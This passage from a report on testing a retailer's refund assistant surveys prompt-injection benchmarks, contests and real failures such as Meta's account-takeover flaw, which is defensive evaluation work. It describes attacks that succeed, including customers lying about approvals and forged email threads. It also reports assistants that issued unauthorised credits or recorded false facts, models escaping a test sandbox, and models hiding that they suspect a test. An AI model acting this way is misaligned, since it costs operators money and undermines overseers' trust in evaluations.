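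### The cost of refusing honest customers

Testers need to report a resistance score together with how often honest customers fail to get what the policy allows, and they need to measure that rate using honest requests that resemble the attacks. An assistant that refuses all refunds to gift cards, even those the policy allows, would still look helpful in a test full of questions about delivery times if it answered them all.

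Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two results in one score. For each attack, r is 1 if the assistant handled it safely and explicitly refused the forbidden part, and 0 otherwise. The share of matching honest requests that it completed is c. The score is the average of r × c over all the attacks. An assistant that refuses everyone or pays everyone therefore gets zero.

Adding safeguards revealed the trade-off. In one version, a second model read the conversation and approved or blocked each change. In another, ordinary code checked each proposed change against the shop's records. Averaged over the six assistants, improper actions fell from 17.3% of attacks to 6.6% with the second model and 8.4% with the code. The share of honest requests completed fell from 92.7% to 85.9% with the second model but rose to 95.6% with the code.

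Suppose that 50,000 of the retailer's 999,000 honest conversations each month are valid refund requests, and that its assistant performs like the TACT-Bench average. Each improper action the assistant takes when dealing with one of the 1,000 hostile customers counts as one wrongful refund.

| Assistant | Wrongful refunds a month | Honest refund requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 50,000 |
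| No added safeguard | 173 | 3,650 |
| Second model checks each change | 66 | 7,045 |
| Code checks each change | 84 | 2,180 |

Compared with no safeguard, the second model prevents 107 wrongful refunds, worth at most $21,400. It also fails 3,395 more honest customers, or about 32 for each wrongful refund it prevents. The retailer saves money only if each of those failures costs it less than about $6.30. Some of the failures are errors or handovers to human staff rather than refusals, but a few minutes of a human agent's time could easily cost that much.

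Judging by wrongful refunds alone, the retailer would choose the second model over the code. With both columns, the code looks clearly better, at least in this shop. Every call it blocked in an honest conversation was one that the task didn't authorise, while in 8% of honest conversations the second model never approved a legitimate change. These averages cover many stories that have nothing to do with refunds, so they illustrate the calculation rather than forecast the retailer's results.

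The combined score is less useful here than the two separate rates because it can't account for the retailer's 50 honest refund requests for every hostile conversation. That ratio also affects how many honest requests the retailer should test. If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit of 0.3% means there could still be up to three wrongful refunds a month. If the assistant completes 1,000 honest test requests without a mistake, the same limit means up to 150 honest customers a month could go without their refund. To limit both groups to the same number of people, the retailer would need 50 times as many honest tests as attacks. It probably doesn't need that many, because an honest customer can usually ask again, but a handful isn't enough.

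### Models playing customers

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for real customers in this kind of test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the assistant asks for it, so the assistant skips the step the test was meant to examine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people to measure how their behaviour differs. That comparison used ordinary service requests, so it's still unclear how closely a model playing a cheating customer resembles a real one.

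Some models refuse to play a customer who cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol, the usual customer in TACT-Bench, declined to play eight of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the researchers left those cases out of the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the customer instead, the assistants failed in all eight. *FraudBench* used the small model GPT-5.4 Nano as its caller because models with more safety training often wouldn't act as fraudsters. A certificate should therefore report separately how many attacks the simulated customer declined to attempt, because counting them as successful defences would make the assistant look safer than it is.

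Simulated customers also tend to be too cooperative, so restarting a conversation often produces much the same one. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) saved conversations partway through and continued them with a different reply from the customer. In the airline simulation, two full conversations per task plus four continuations exposed failures in 43 tasks, while six full conversations exposed failures in 40 and used slightly more text. These customers weren't attackers, but the same technique could help a retailer find weak points that appear only late in a conversation.

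### Invented shops and plausible lies

The policies and software are simulated too. TACT-Bench's tools carry out some actions that the written policy forbids, to test whether the assistant follows the policy on its own. A real payment system might reject those actions, and a real shop may have exceptions and contradictory rules that the simulation omits. A good score in a simulated shop is a reason to consider a model for handling refunds, but it doesn't replace a test of the retailer's own system.

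Many of the successful attacks contained nothing that a filter for injected instructions would detect. In one TACT-Bench conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly refused to issue a store credit that needed prior approval. The customer then claimed that a supervisor had approved it and the record might be out of date. The assistant issued the credit to see whether the system would reject it and, when the credit went through, took that as proof of the approval. In another conversation, Mistral Large 3 sent a replacement sofa and recorded that a technician had declared the old one a total loss, although no technician had visited.

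Both assistants could have avoided the mistake by relying on the shop's records, so both cases count as failures of the assistant. TACT-Bench contains only attacks of this type, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues made sure that every forbidden outcome conflicts with a rule in the written policy. An assistant could therefore pass every TACT-Bench attack and still pay $200 to a customer who lies about a cracked lamp.

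## Public attack contests and developers' release tests

A retailer that can't afford to build a simulated shop can still look up how its model did in other people's tests. Security firms run public contests with cash prizes, and developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Most operators could never pay for tests this large, and some recent scores are very good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections. It's much less clear that a score like this belongs in a certificate for an assistant that handles a shop's refunds.

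### A contest where the attacks kept working

Gray Swan has run 19 public contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The best documented is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest with 464 entrants that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026. It followed a 2025 competition by Zou and colleagues, in which the public attacked agents that call tools, and added agents that write code or operate a computer screen.

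Each scenario began partway through a conversation, when the assistant was about to read text written by the entrant, such as a marketing email. The entrant saw how the assistant responded and could then try again. Entrants knew which action they had to make the assistant take, but the organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could target a famous one.

All 13 models failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in anywhere from 0.5% of attempts, against Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13 of them. General ability didn't explain much of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more, which was also a finding of the 2025 competition.

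Successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, whereas they would have levelled off towards the end if entrants had been using up a limited supply of weaknesses. For several models, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a trick that worked and reused it. A red team that stopped at 4,000 attempts would have reported too low a success rate for those models.

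A team's failure to find more attacks is weak evidence for certifying an assistant. About one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5. At that rate, a team that makes 200 independent attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successful attack, and it could easily conclude that none remained.

Successes could keep rising without entrants finding new weaknesses, because nobody repaired the models during the contest. The aircraft programmers removed each bug they found, which is partly why their failures became rarer. The contest organisers also discarded only exact duplicates, so a reworded version of a working attack counted as a new success. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 63 were close variants of a single template, all written by one entrant. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Such variants are still a risk to the retailer, because a cheat can reword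 a working attack too.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, since real attackers would know less about the conversation and the available tools. That seems only partly right, because a skilled attacker with the same information as the entrants would beat their average.

### Attacks that carry over

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed the sampled attacks against every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

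A tester who relies on old attacks therefore needs to know which models those attacks defeated. The organisers publicly released 95 of their attacks, responsibly choosing ones that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A certifier who ran this set against one of those closed models would probably see no successes. The formula for a clean run would then give an upper limit of 3.1% on the attack success rate, but that result would reflect how the attacks were chosen and provide almost no evidence about the model's resistance.

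The Arena tested only indirect injection, so no entrant played a customer messaging a refund assistant directly. The closest scenarios were those in which the assistant called tools for jobs such as shopping and finance. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 2.5% in the coding scenarios. Each attack also had to work in one turn, whereas a customer can keep trying over many turns.

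Gray Swan's newest contest, in late November 2026, was much larger. It attracted 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the Arena's.

Only 1,179 of the entrants, about a quarter, broke any model. If a company hired three entrants at random, there would be a 40% chance that none of them had broken one. Professional red teams are presumably better than randomly chosen entrants, but a certificate based on three experts finding nothing should also list what those experts have broken before.

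### Six thousand emails and no leak

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval ran a contest on a site called hackmyclaw.com. He gave a secret to an AI assistant built with OpenClaw, agent software that can read email, and invited strangers to extract the secret by writing to the assistant. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts. By then, the contest had cost $500 in model fees and a Google account had been suspended. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions included four short rules about things it must never do because of an email, such as revealing credentials or running code.

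With no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.05%. The attempts weren't fully independent, but that matters less here than it did for the 60 testers who made 100 attempts each, because these 2,000 people averaged only three each. If the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.1, the limit rises only to 0.06%. Even if each person's attempts count as a single observation, it is 0.15%.

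This is a good result for the assistant, secret and attackers in that test. It doesn't carry over to the refund assistant, mainly because Irarrázaval's assistant had an easier rule to follow. It never had a good reason to send the secret to a stranger, so it could refuse every such request without turning down a legitimate one. The refund assistant has to pay some of the people who ask and decide which ones partly from what they write.

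The participants also had different incentives. Someone who expects to collect $200 many times over has more reason to spend a week on attacks than someone who sends three emails to win a public challenge. Willison found the result surprising but consistent with the effort developers have put into resisting injections. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

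Anthropic's own tests of the same model show how far a result can move when the task changes.

### One model, several success rates

The system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports attack success by setting, by number of attempts and by whether Anthropic had turned on extra safeguards. According to VentureBeat's summary, the model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without the extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

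A salesperson could truthfully quote either 0% or 78.6% for this model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, because a buyer who saw only the 0% figure would have no reason to suspect the higher one.

The figures are also less precise than they look. Both of the 200-attempt percentages are multiples of 1/14, as they were for Opus 4.5, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. If so, attackers broke 11 of them without the safeguards and eight with them. A difference of three scenarios could be due to chance, so the retailer cannot safely assume that the safeguards remove a quarter of its risk.

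Later models don't improve on every test. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against these models and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic may have used stronger attacks by then. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April, in its coding and computer-use tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to that point, so two reasonable tests of injection resistance in the same document ranked the same models differently.

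The results in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra have a similar spread. Attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded 0.01% of the time when they came from the user and 0.21% when they came through outside content. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%. The last figure is higher partly because it covers more attempts and partly because Gray Swan had selected attacks known to work on at least one target.

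### The newest scores

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Argon and Carbon, had the lowest injection rates in Gray Swan's results by December 2026, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, with attackers breaking it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

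*FrontierBreach*, a separate test by the security company PromptArmor, adds attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its published percentages are all consistent with 210 test runs per model. The table compares its results with those from Gray Swan's attacks.

| Model | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
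| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |

The figures for Opus 5 and the two OpenAI models come from tests at release, and those for Gemini 4 come from the tracker. They are not all directly comparable. Opus 5's 2.0% in July would put it ahead of both Gemini models, but Anthropic's models rank behind Google's on the tracker. Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of its benchmark, which may explain the discrepancy.

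The two tests agree that Gemini 4 is hard to break and GPT-5.6 Sol is much easier. They disagree about Opus 5, which looks about four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks and slightly less resistant on PromptArmor's, where the gap is well within the margin of error. A retailer choosing between those two models can't settle the matter from either column. (PromptArmor also describes its benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to square with Gray Swan's 2.5%.)

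Gray Swan's summary lists jailbreak results for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a single attempt, attackers got help with chemical weapons 1.4% of the time and with biological weapons 2.9% of the time. These rates give a retailer little evidence about whether its assistant would resist attacks involving refunds.

### How much has resistance improved?

Measured resistance has improved a great deal in about a year. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers broke that model in a third of cases within ten attempts. Opus 5's rate the following July was 2.0% within 15 attempts. Google had the most vulnerable model in the Arena and later took the top two places in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI cut its rate from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and it has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score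 too well for the results to be informative.

Developers' training for one benchmark probably doesn't explain all of these results. PromptArmor built its attacks separately and also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and Irarrázaval's visitors could write whatever they liked. A retailer that replaces a 2025 model with one of the best current ones is very probably reducing its risk, which matters for a certificate based on a bounded rate.

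The size of the reduction is more doubtful, because many of the release tests reuse old attacks. The 1,810 attacks in the test of GPT-6 Astra came from contests in the first months of 2026, so they show how well the model resists attacks that people had already found. In a benchmark of pre-written attacks, "within 15 attempts" means 15 draws from a collection, without the memory of earlier failures that helped attackers so much in the laboratory. The attacks that PIMiner and Google's swarm of agents wrote themselves are closer to those of a financially motivated attacker.

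Developers may also have trained their models on similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help improve them. Sharing attacks after a contest is the right thing to do, but it makes later attacks of the same type a weaker test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to limit this problem. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red's evaluations to measure their resistance to injection. Its jailbreak tests include attackers that it kept out of training, but in the card it reports no such precaution for the injection tests. As He and colleagues found with smaller models, training against one attacker can leave a model vulnerable to another.

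Test settings also varied. Most models in the Arena ran with extended reasoning switched off. The replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without it and 30% with it. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. OpenAI used a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled for Gray Swan's attacks but tested jailbreaks without the production safeguards. These choices are all defensible, but a retailer that turns reasoning down to save money is using a different configuration from the one the developer tested.

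A test result showing no successful attacks can also be overturned quickly. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in its coding product that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the product, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

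Counting all 720 runs as independent would have given an upper limit of 0.4%, and counting only the 72 scenarios would have given 4.1%. Both limits were correct for attacks like those in the test, but Rehberger's attack probably wasn't like them, because it didn't instruct the model to do anything harmful. Heaton thinks the problem is how narrow the claim behind such a number usually is, and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

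### What the scores leave out about customers

Most published figures cover attacks that hide text in emails, files and web pages. Developers understandably focus on these attacks, which harm their users. Far fewer results cover direct injection, which mainly harms the operator.

The available results look excellent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks in chat, but failed more often against attacks through tools and outside content. For GPT-6 Astra, a 0.01% success rate for direct attacks would mean about one wrongful refund a year at the retailer if each of its 12,000 hostile conversations contained one attack, and about 12 if each contained ten.

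But in TACT-Bench's simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 12.4% of attacks. At that rate, the retailer would pay nearly 1,500 wrongful refunds a year. The results probably differ so much because OpenAI defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, whereas the customers in TACT-Bench mostly lie about the facts.

The second result seems far more relevant to a refund desk, even though it comes from 153 attacks and the first comes from a developer with a powerful automated attacker. If a supplier offers a figure for direct injection, the retailer should ask how many of the test conversations contained a plausible lie that the assistant could have checked.

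### From the model to the refund desk

A developer never tests the retailer's own system prompt, and OpenAI's results show that a few lines of instruction can change the outcome a lot.

OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. Some runs included a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and ask the user. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% of the relevant cases to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, it lowered the rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and it made no real difference to how often that model leaked data.

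These weren't injection attacks, but they show why nobody can apply a standard correction to a developer's score to account for the operator's instructions. The same policy made one model about five times safer with money and the other less than twice as safe. The policy would also give little protection at a refund desk, where the user who must approve the action may be the one trying to cheat.

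Tools matter at least as much, and no system card covers a tool that the retailer wrote last month. The retailer can use published scores to choose which models to try, but it would still need to check that the chosen model resists prompt injection in its own assistant, with its own tools connected.

### When the model changes

Even a thorough test of the finished assistant is soon out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 was out by 10 November. Anthropic released at least six newer models within a year of releasing Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so an annual certificate would have outlasted several generations of the assistant it certified.

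An operator can often stay on an older version for a while, but the same name doesn't guarantee the same model. OpenAI warns in its card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Anthropic sometimes sends a request to a different model. If Fable 5.2's filters block a question as too risky, Opus 4.8 answers when the topic is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers when it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Refund conversations shouldn't trigger those filters often, but a certificate that lists only "Fable 5.2" doesn't fully specify which model will reply.

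Updates can make a model worse in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying it found regressions in the two GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI caught that problem because it tests for jailbreaks, but it has no reason to test whether an update has made the model more willing to believe a customer who says a parcel never arrived.

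A certificate should specify the exact configuration tested and lapse when any part of it changes. Repeating the test after every change is expensive if it involves 700,000 attacks. After a minor change, a retailer might reasonably settle for a smaller test, but the certificate should then give the wider limit that the smaller test supports. Replaying attacks that worked before is cheap and worth doing, but it can only show that old weaknesses have come back, and a new version may have new ones.

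### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on the model behaving with testers as it would with customers. This is increasingly doubtful for recent models because they sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Zvi quotes OpenAI's similar finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects future versions to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. That forecast may be too strong, but evaluation awareness has increased in both companies' newest models.

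In one safety test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This may well be a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test most often, and the score alone can't show whether it behaved better or was just better at guessing that it was being tested.

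Nobody seems to have measured how much test detection affects the results of injection tests on service assistants, but its possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the retailer's assistant detects a share r of the test conversations and never fails in those. Then only n(1 − r) of n failed attacks are evidence of how it behaves with real customers, and the upper limit on its failure rate becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − r)). If 3,000 attacks fail and the assistant detected two-thirds of them, the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.1%. If it detected all of them, the test provides no limit. Detection could also make the test overstate the failure rate, if a model gives away money more readily when it treats the shop as imaginary and the loss as harmless.

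The retailer can't easily find out what r is. OpenAI looks for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and it revised its card to emphasise that this measures only what the model puts into words. OpenAI also reports in the card that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count of stated suspicions may therefore mean either that the model has few suspicions or that it leaves them out of its written reasoning.

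A model can also do unusually well in a scenario because the scenario resembles its training, even if the model suspects nothing. Dziemian and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the low attack success rate in their coding scenarios. The conversations in those scenarios came from real coding sessions and may have looked like the examples developers use in safety training.

More realistic tests should help with both problems. OpenAI partly does this by simulating how a new model would have handled more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its employees. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The retailer could run a new version of its assistant on conversations from last month's logs, with the customers' names changed. A logged customer can't react to a new reply, so a tester or simulated customer eventually has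 to take over, and the conversation may look artificial from then on.

Unlike a model's developer, the retailer can also place real orders under ordinary names and pay people to seek refunds they aren't owed through the same chat window as everyone else, much as shops have long used mystery shoppers at the till. These testers would be slower and more expensive than a program. At 20 conversations a day each, ten of them would need 15 working days to make 3,000 attempts. But the assistant would receive a genuine order record and messages from an impatient customer, with very little to indicate that the customer was working for the retailer.

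## Failures of assistants already in use

In the best-known failure of a service assistant, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 by asking Meta's support assistant to attach a new email address to each one. A single tester posing as a customer could probably have found the flaw.

### Account takeovers at Meta

In March, Meta (2026) announced a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and act on some requests, such as resetting a password. It had begun helping people who couldn't log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. This job is hard to automate safely because someone who has lost both their password and access to their old email account has an honest reason to give a new email address, but a thief will make exactly the same request.

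To recover an account, a service usually sends a code or link to the email address on file and assumes that whoever can read it owns the account. In the takeovers, the assistant sent the code to an address the hacker had just supplied. Entering the code showed only that the hacker could read mail at that address, but it still let the hacker set a new password and lock the owner out. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch independently confirmed this by checking that the mailbox in one hacker's video had received the code.

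Meta explained the failure in letters to state officials. In the copy sent to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), it says the recovery tool worked as intended, but a bug "in a separate code path" meant that the system didn't properly check that the address supplied matched the one on the account. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back.

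Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach from 17 April, 44 days before its discovery, and puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Both dates are a little uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says takeovers reportedly continued after Meta announced a fix.

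The hackers posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House's old account and from that of a senior Space Force official. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they also stole short usernames, which collectors buy, and told followers that the haul was worth more than half a million dollars. Most victims were less famous. Meta says it doesn't know what private information the hackers saw, but they could have read direct messages. Some victims complained to 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

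### Two counts of the damage

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that Meta's internal documents put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, more than in the official notice. According to the documents, hackers breached 20,000 of these accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

The difference probably comes from two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a texted code. The 20,225 are users without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone reset through the tool and whose accounts someone then probably entered. Engadget says hackers could also trigger resets on protected accounts but couldn't get into them. Those accounts would explain most of the other 14,000 or so, although Isaac and Tan don't give a breakdown.

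Meta calls its count of 20,225 an upper bound, because in some cases the person who logged in after the reset may have been the real owner.

The number of failures a certificate should report depends on the rule it covers. The larger count is closer to that number if the rule is that a stranger can never obtain a reset for someone else's account, but the number is at most 20,225 if the rule is only that a stranger can never get into the account. On this reading, two-factor authentication stopped about 40% of the attacks after the assistant and the recovery software had both failed to stop them.

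### Whether this was prompt injection

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection. The hackers made a request, and the assistant carried it out. They didn't disguise their text as a system message or argue with a refusal. Bradbury (2026), in *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, calls the assistant a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher who spoke to Krebs on Security, compared the assistant to a human support worker who lets a caller talk them into giving away access.

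Whether this was prompt injection depends on what Meta had told the assistant to do, and Meta's letter doesn't include the system prompt. If Meta told it to confirm ownership before attaching an address, a polite request was enough to make it drop the rule, which was a crude direct injection. If Meta told it to pass the address to the recovery software and let the software decide, the assistant followed its instructions throughout.

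Meta's account fits the second possibility. The company has an interest in that explanation, since it had just introduced a customer-service agent for other businesses when its spokesman told Isaac and Tan that the AI agent wasn't to blame. But the explanation is probably true, because Meta also gave it to state officials in some detail, and the remedy it describes is a repaired check in ordinary code.

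If Meta's version is right, it still offers buyers little comfort, because a certificate that the assistant resisted prompt injection could have been accurate throughout those 44 days.

### The test that would have caught it

A test of the model alone would probably have missed the flaw. The model can't determine from a conversation whether an email address belongs to an account, because only the account record contains that information. Testers usually connect the model to simulated tools, and a simulated recovery tool built from the specification would include the address check that the real tool lacked. The model would pass on the hacker's address, the simulated tool would reject it, and the testers would record a successful defence.

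TACT-Bench's permissive tools avoid this particular mistake, but they would also fail an assistant that sensibly leaves the check to software that works.

Testing the whole system would have required two Instagram accounts and a spare mailbox. The tester would ask for a reset of one account, give an address the account had never used, and check whether anything arrived. If such requests worked even half the time, five independent tries would have had only about a 3% chance of missing the problem. The failure was evidently common, so finding it depended more on someone thinking to try it than on the number of attempts.

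The tester would also have had to try it in the right place, because the bug was in a separate code path. Someone who tested only Instagram's ordinary password page might have seen a correct rejection. Isaac and Tan describe internal documents that mention several ways into Meta's support products. Meta paused one, an experimental chat for forgotten passwords, and left the others running. A certificate for the retailer should therefore list every route a customer can take to the refund tool, including the website, app, email and phone line, and the testers should attack through each.

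### Failures at other companies

In most other public cases, the assistant had less power or the attackers were researchers, so the known harm is much smaller. The oldest well-known example is from late 2023, when a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based sales bot to agree to sell a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. This was a failure of the model, and it fits the definition of direct injection much better than the Instagram takeovers do. Fast Company mentions no actual sale, so the damage seems to have been embarrassment. (A chatbot's words can cost money even so: a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund rule that its chatbot had invented.)

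Between late 2025 and early 2026, people got past the shopping instructions of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and used it as a free general-purpose chatbot, consuming Amazon's computing time. According to Reddit users, the only barrier was a simple keyword filter. Researchers also found that Rufus refused to help a customer find an ordinary item of clothing, then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. Both the model and the filter failed. Fast Company gives no figure for the cost, and nothing in its report suggests that anyone obtained money or another customer's data. A retailer might reasonably tolerate such misuse at a refund desk, as long as its certificate doesn't count it as a wrongful refund.

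The most technical case involves a major retailer that the security company Rein Security has not named. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes how Rein's researchers went from the public app to running their own code in the assistant's back-end environment. They exploited several weaknesses together: the model accepted instructions from outside web pages, the app screened chat messages more strictly than search-box text, and the software behind the assistant let the researchers run unauthorized code.

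Rein says its researchers looked at no other customer's data, so the case shows a risk of harm but no actual harm. It is also difficult to check, because outsiders can't examine an unnamed retailer's assistant. Rein has an interest in the finding, since it argues that companies need to watch what their agents do instead of relying on filters for prompts and replies. But giving the search box a weaker filter than the chat window is a plausible and very ordinary mistake. It resembles the problem with Meta's separate code path, since a tester who attacked only the chat window would have met the stronger filter.

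Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, tested many companies' assistants and presented his findings at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. Intigriti runs bug bounties, which are payments that companies make to people who report security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that a few weekends of testing earned more than $50,000.

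Most of the reported failures were in identity checks. Some assistants accepted a forged sender address as proof that an email came from a customer, and then used that customer's account. Others limited wrong guesses at a security code, but an attacker could get around the limit. In one example, an assistant treated a forged email thread as its own company's approval and granted a $4,200 refund. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that even a chatbot with no injection problem can be misused if nothing checks who is asking for an action.

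Human approval didn't always help. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that an employee and an assistant can open the same email and see different text, so the employee may approve a harmless-looking request while the assistant acts on a different one. If the retailer wants staff to approve larger refunds, its testers should also attack the approval step and check that the employee sees the order record and the exact payment the software will make.

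Researchers ran these tests, and the write-up describes no thefts from customers. The bounties are still decent evidence that the flaws were real, because companies don't usually pay for reports they consider false. They are weaker evidence about which flaws are most common, because De Ceukelaire is good at finding mistakes in how companies handle email, and another researcher might have found different flaws.

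### Stories that the companies call fake

In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's support assistant, supposedly named Grimace, would write and debug computer code for anyone who asked. The story received about 1.6 million views. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. In March, a nearly identical story had spread about Pepper, Chipotle's assistant. A Chipotle spokeswoman said that someone had faked the image with Photoshop, and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't write code.

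The Chipotle denial is more convincing than the McDonald's denial because it comes from a named person and includes a technical claim that would embarrass the company if it were wrong. The McDonald's denial comes from an anonymous source, and a company has an obvious motive to deny such a story. However, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so thousands of reposts provide no more evidence than the first post did.

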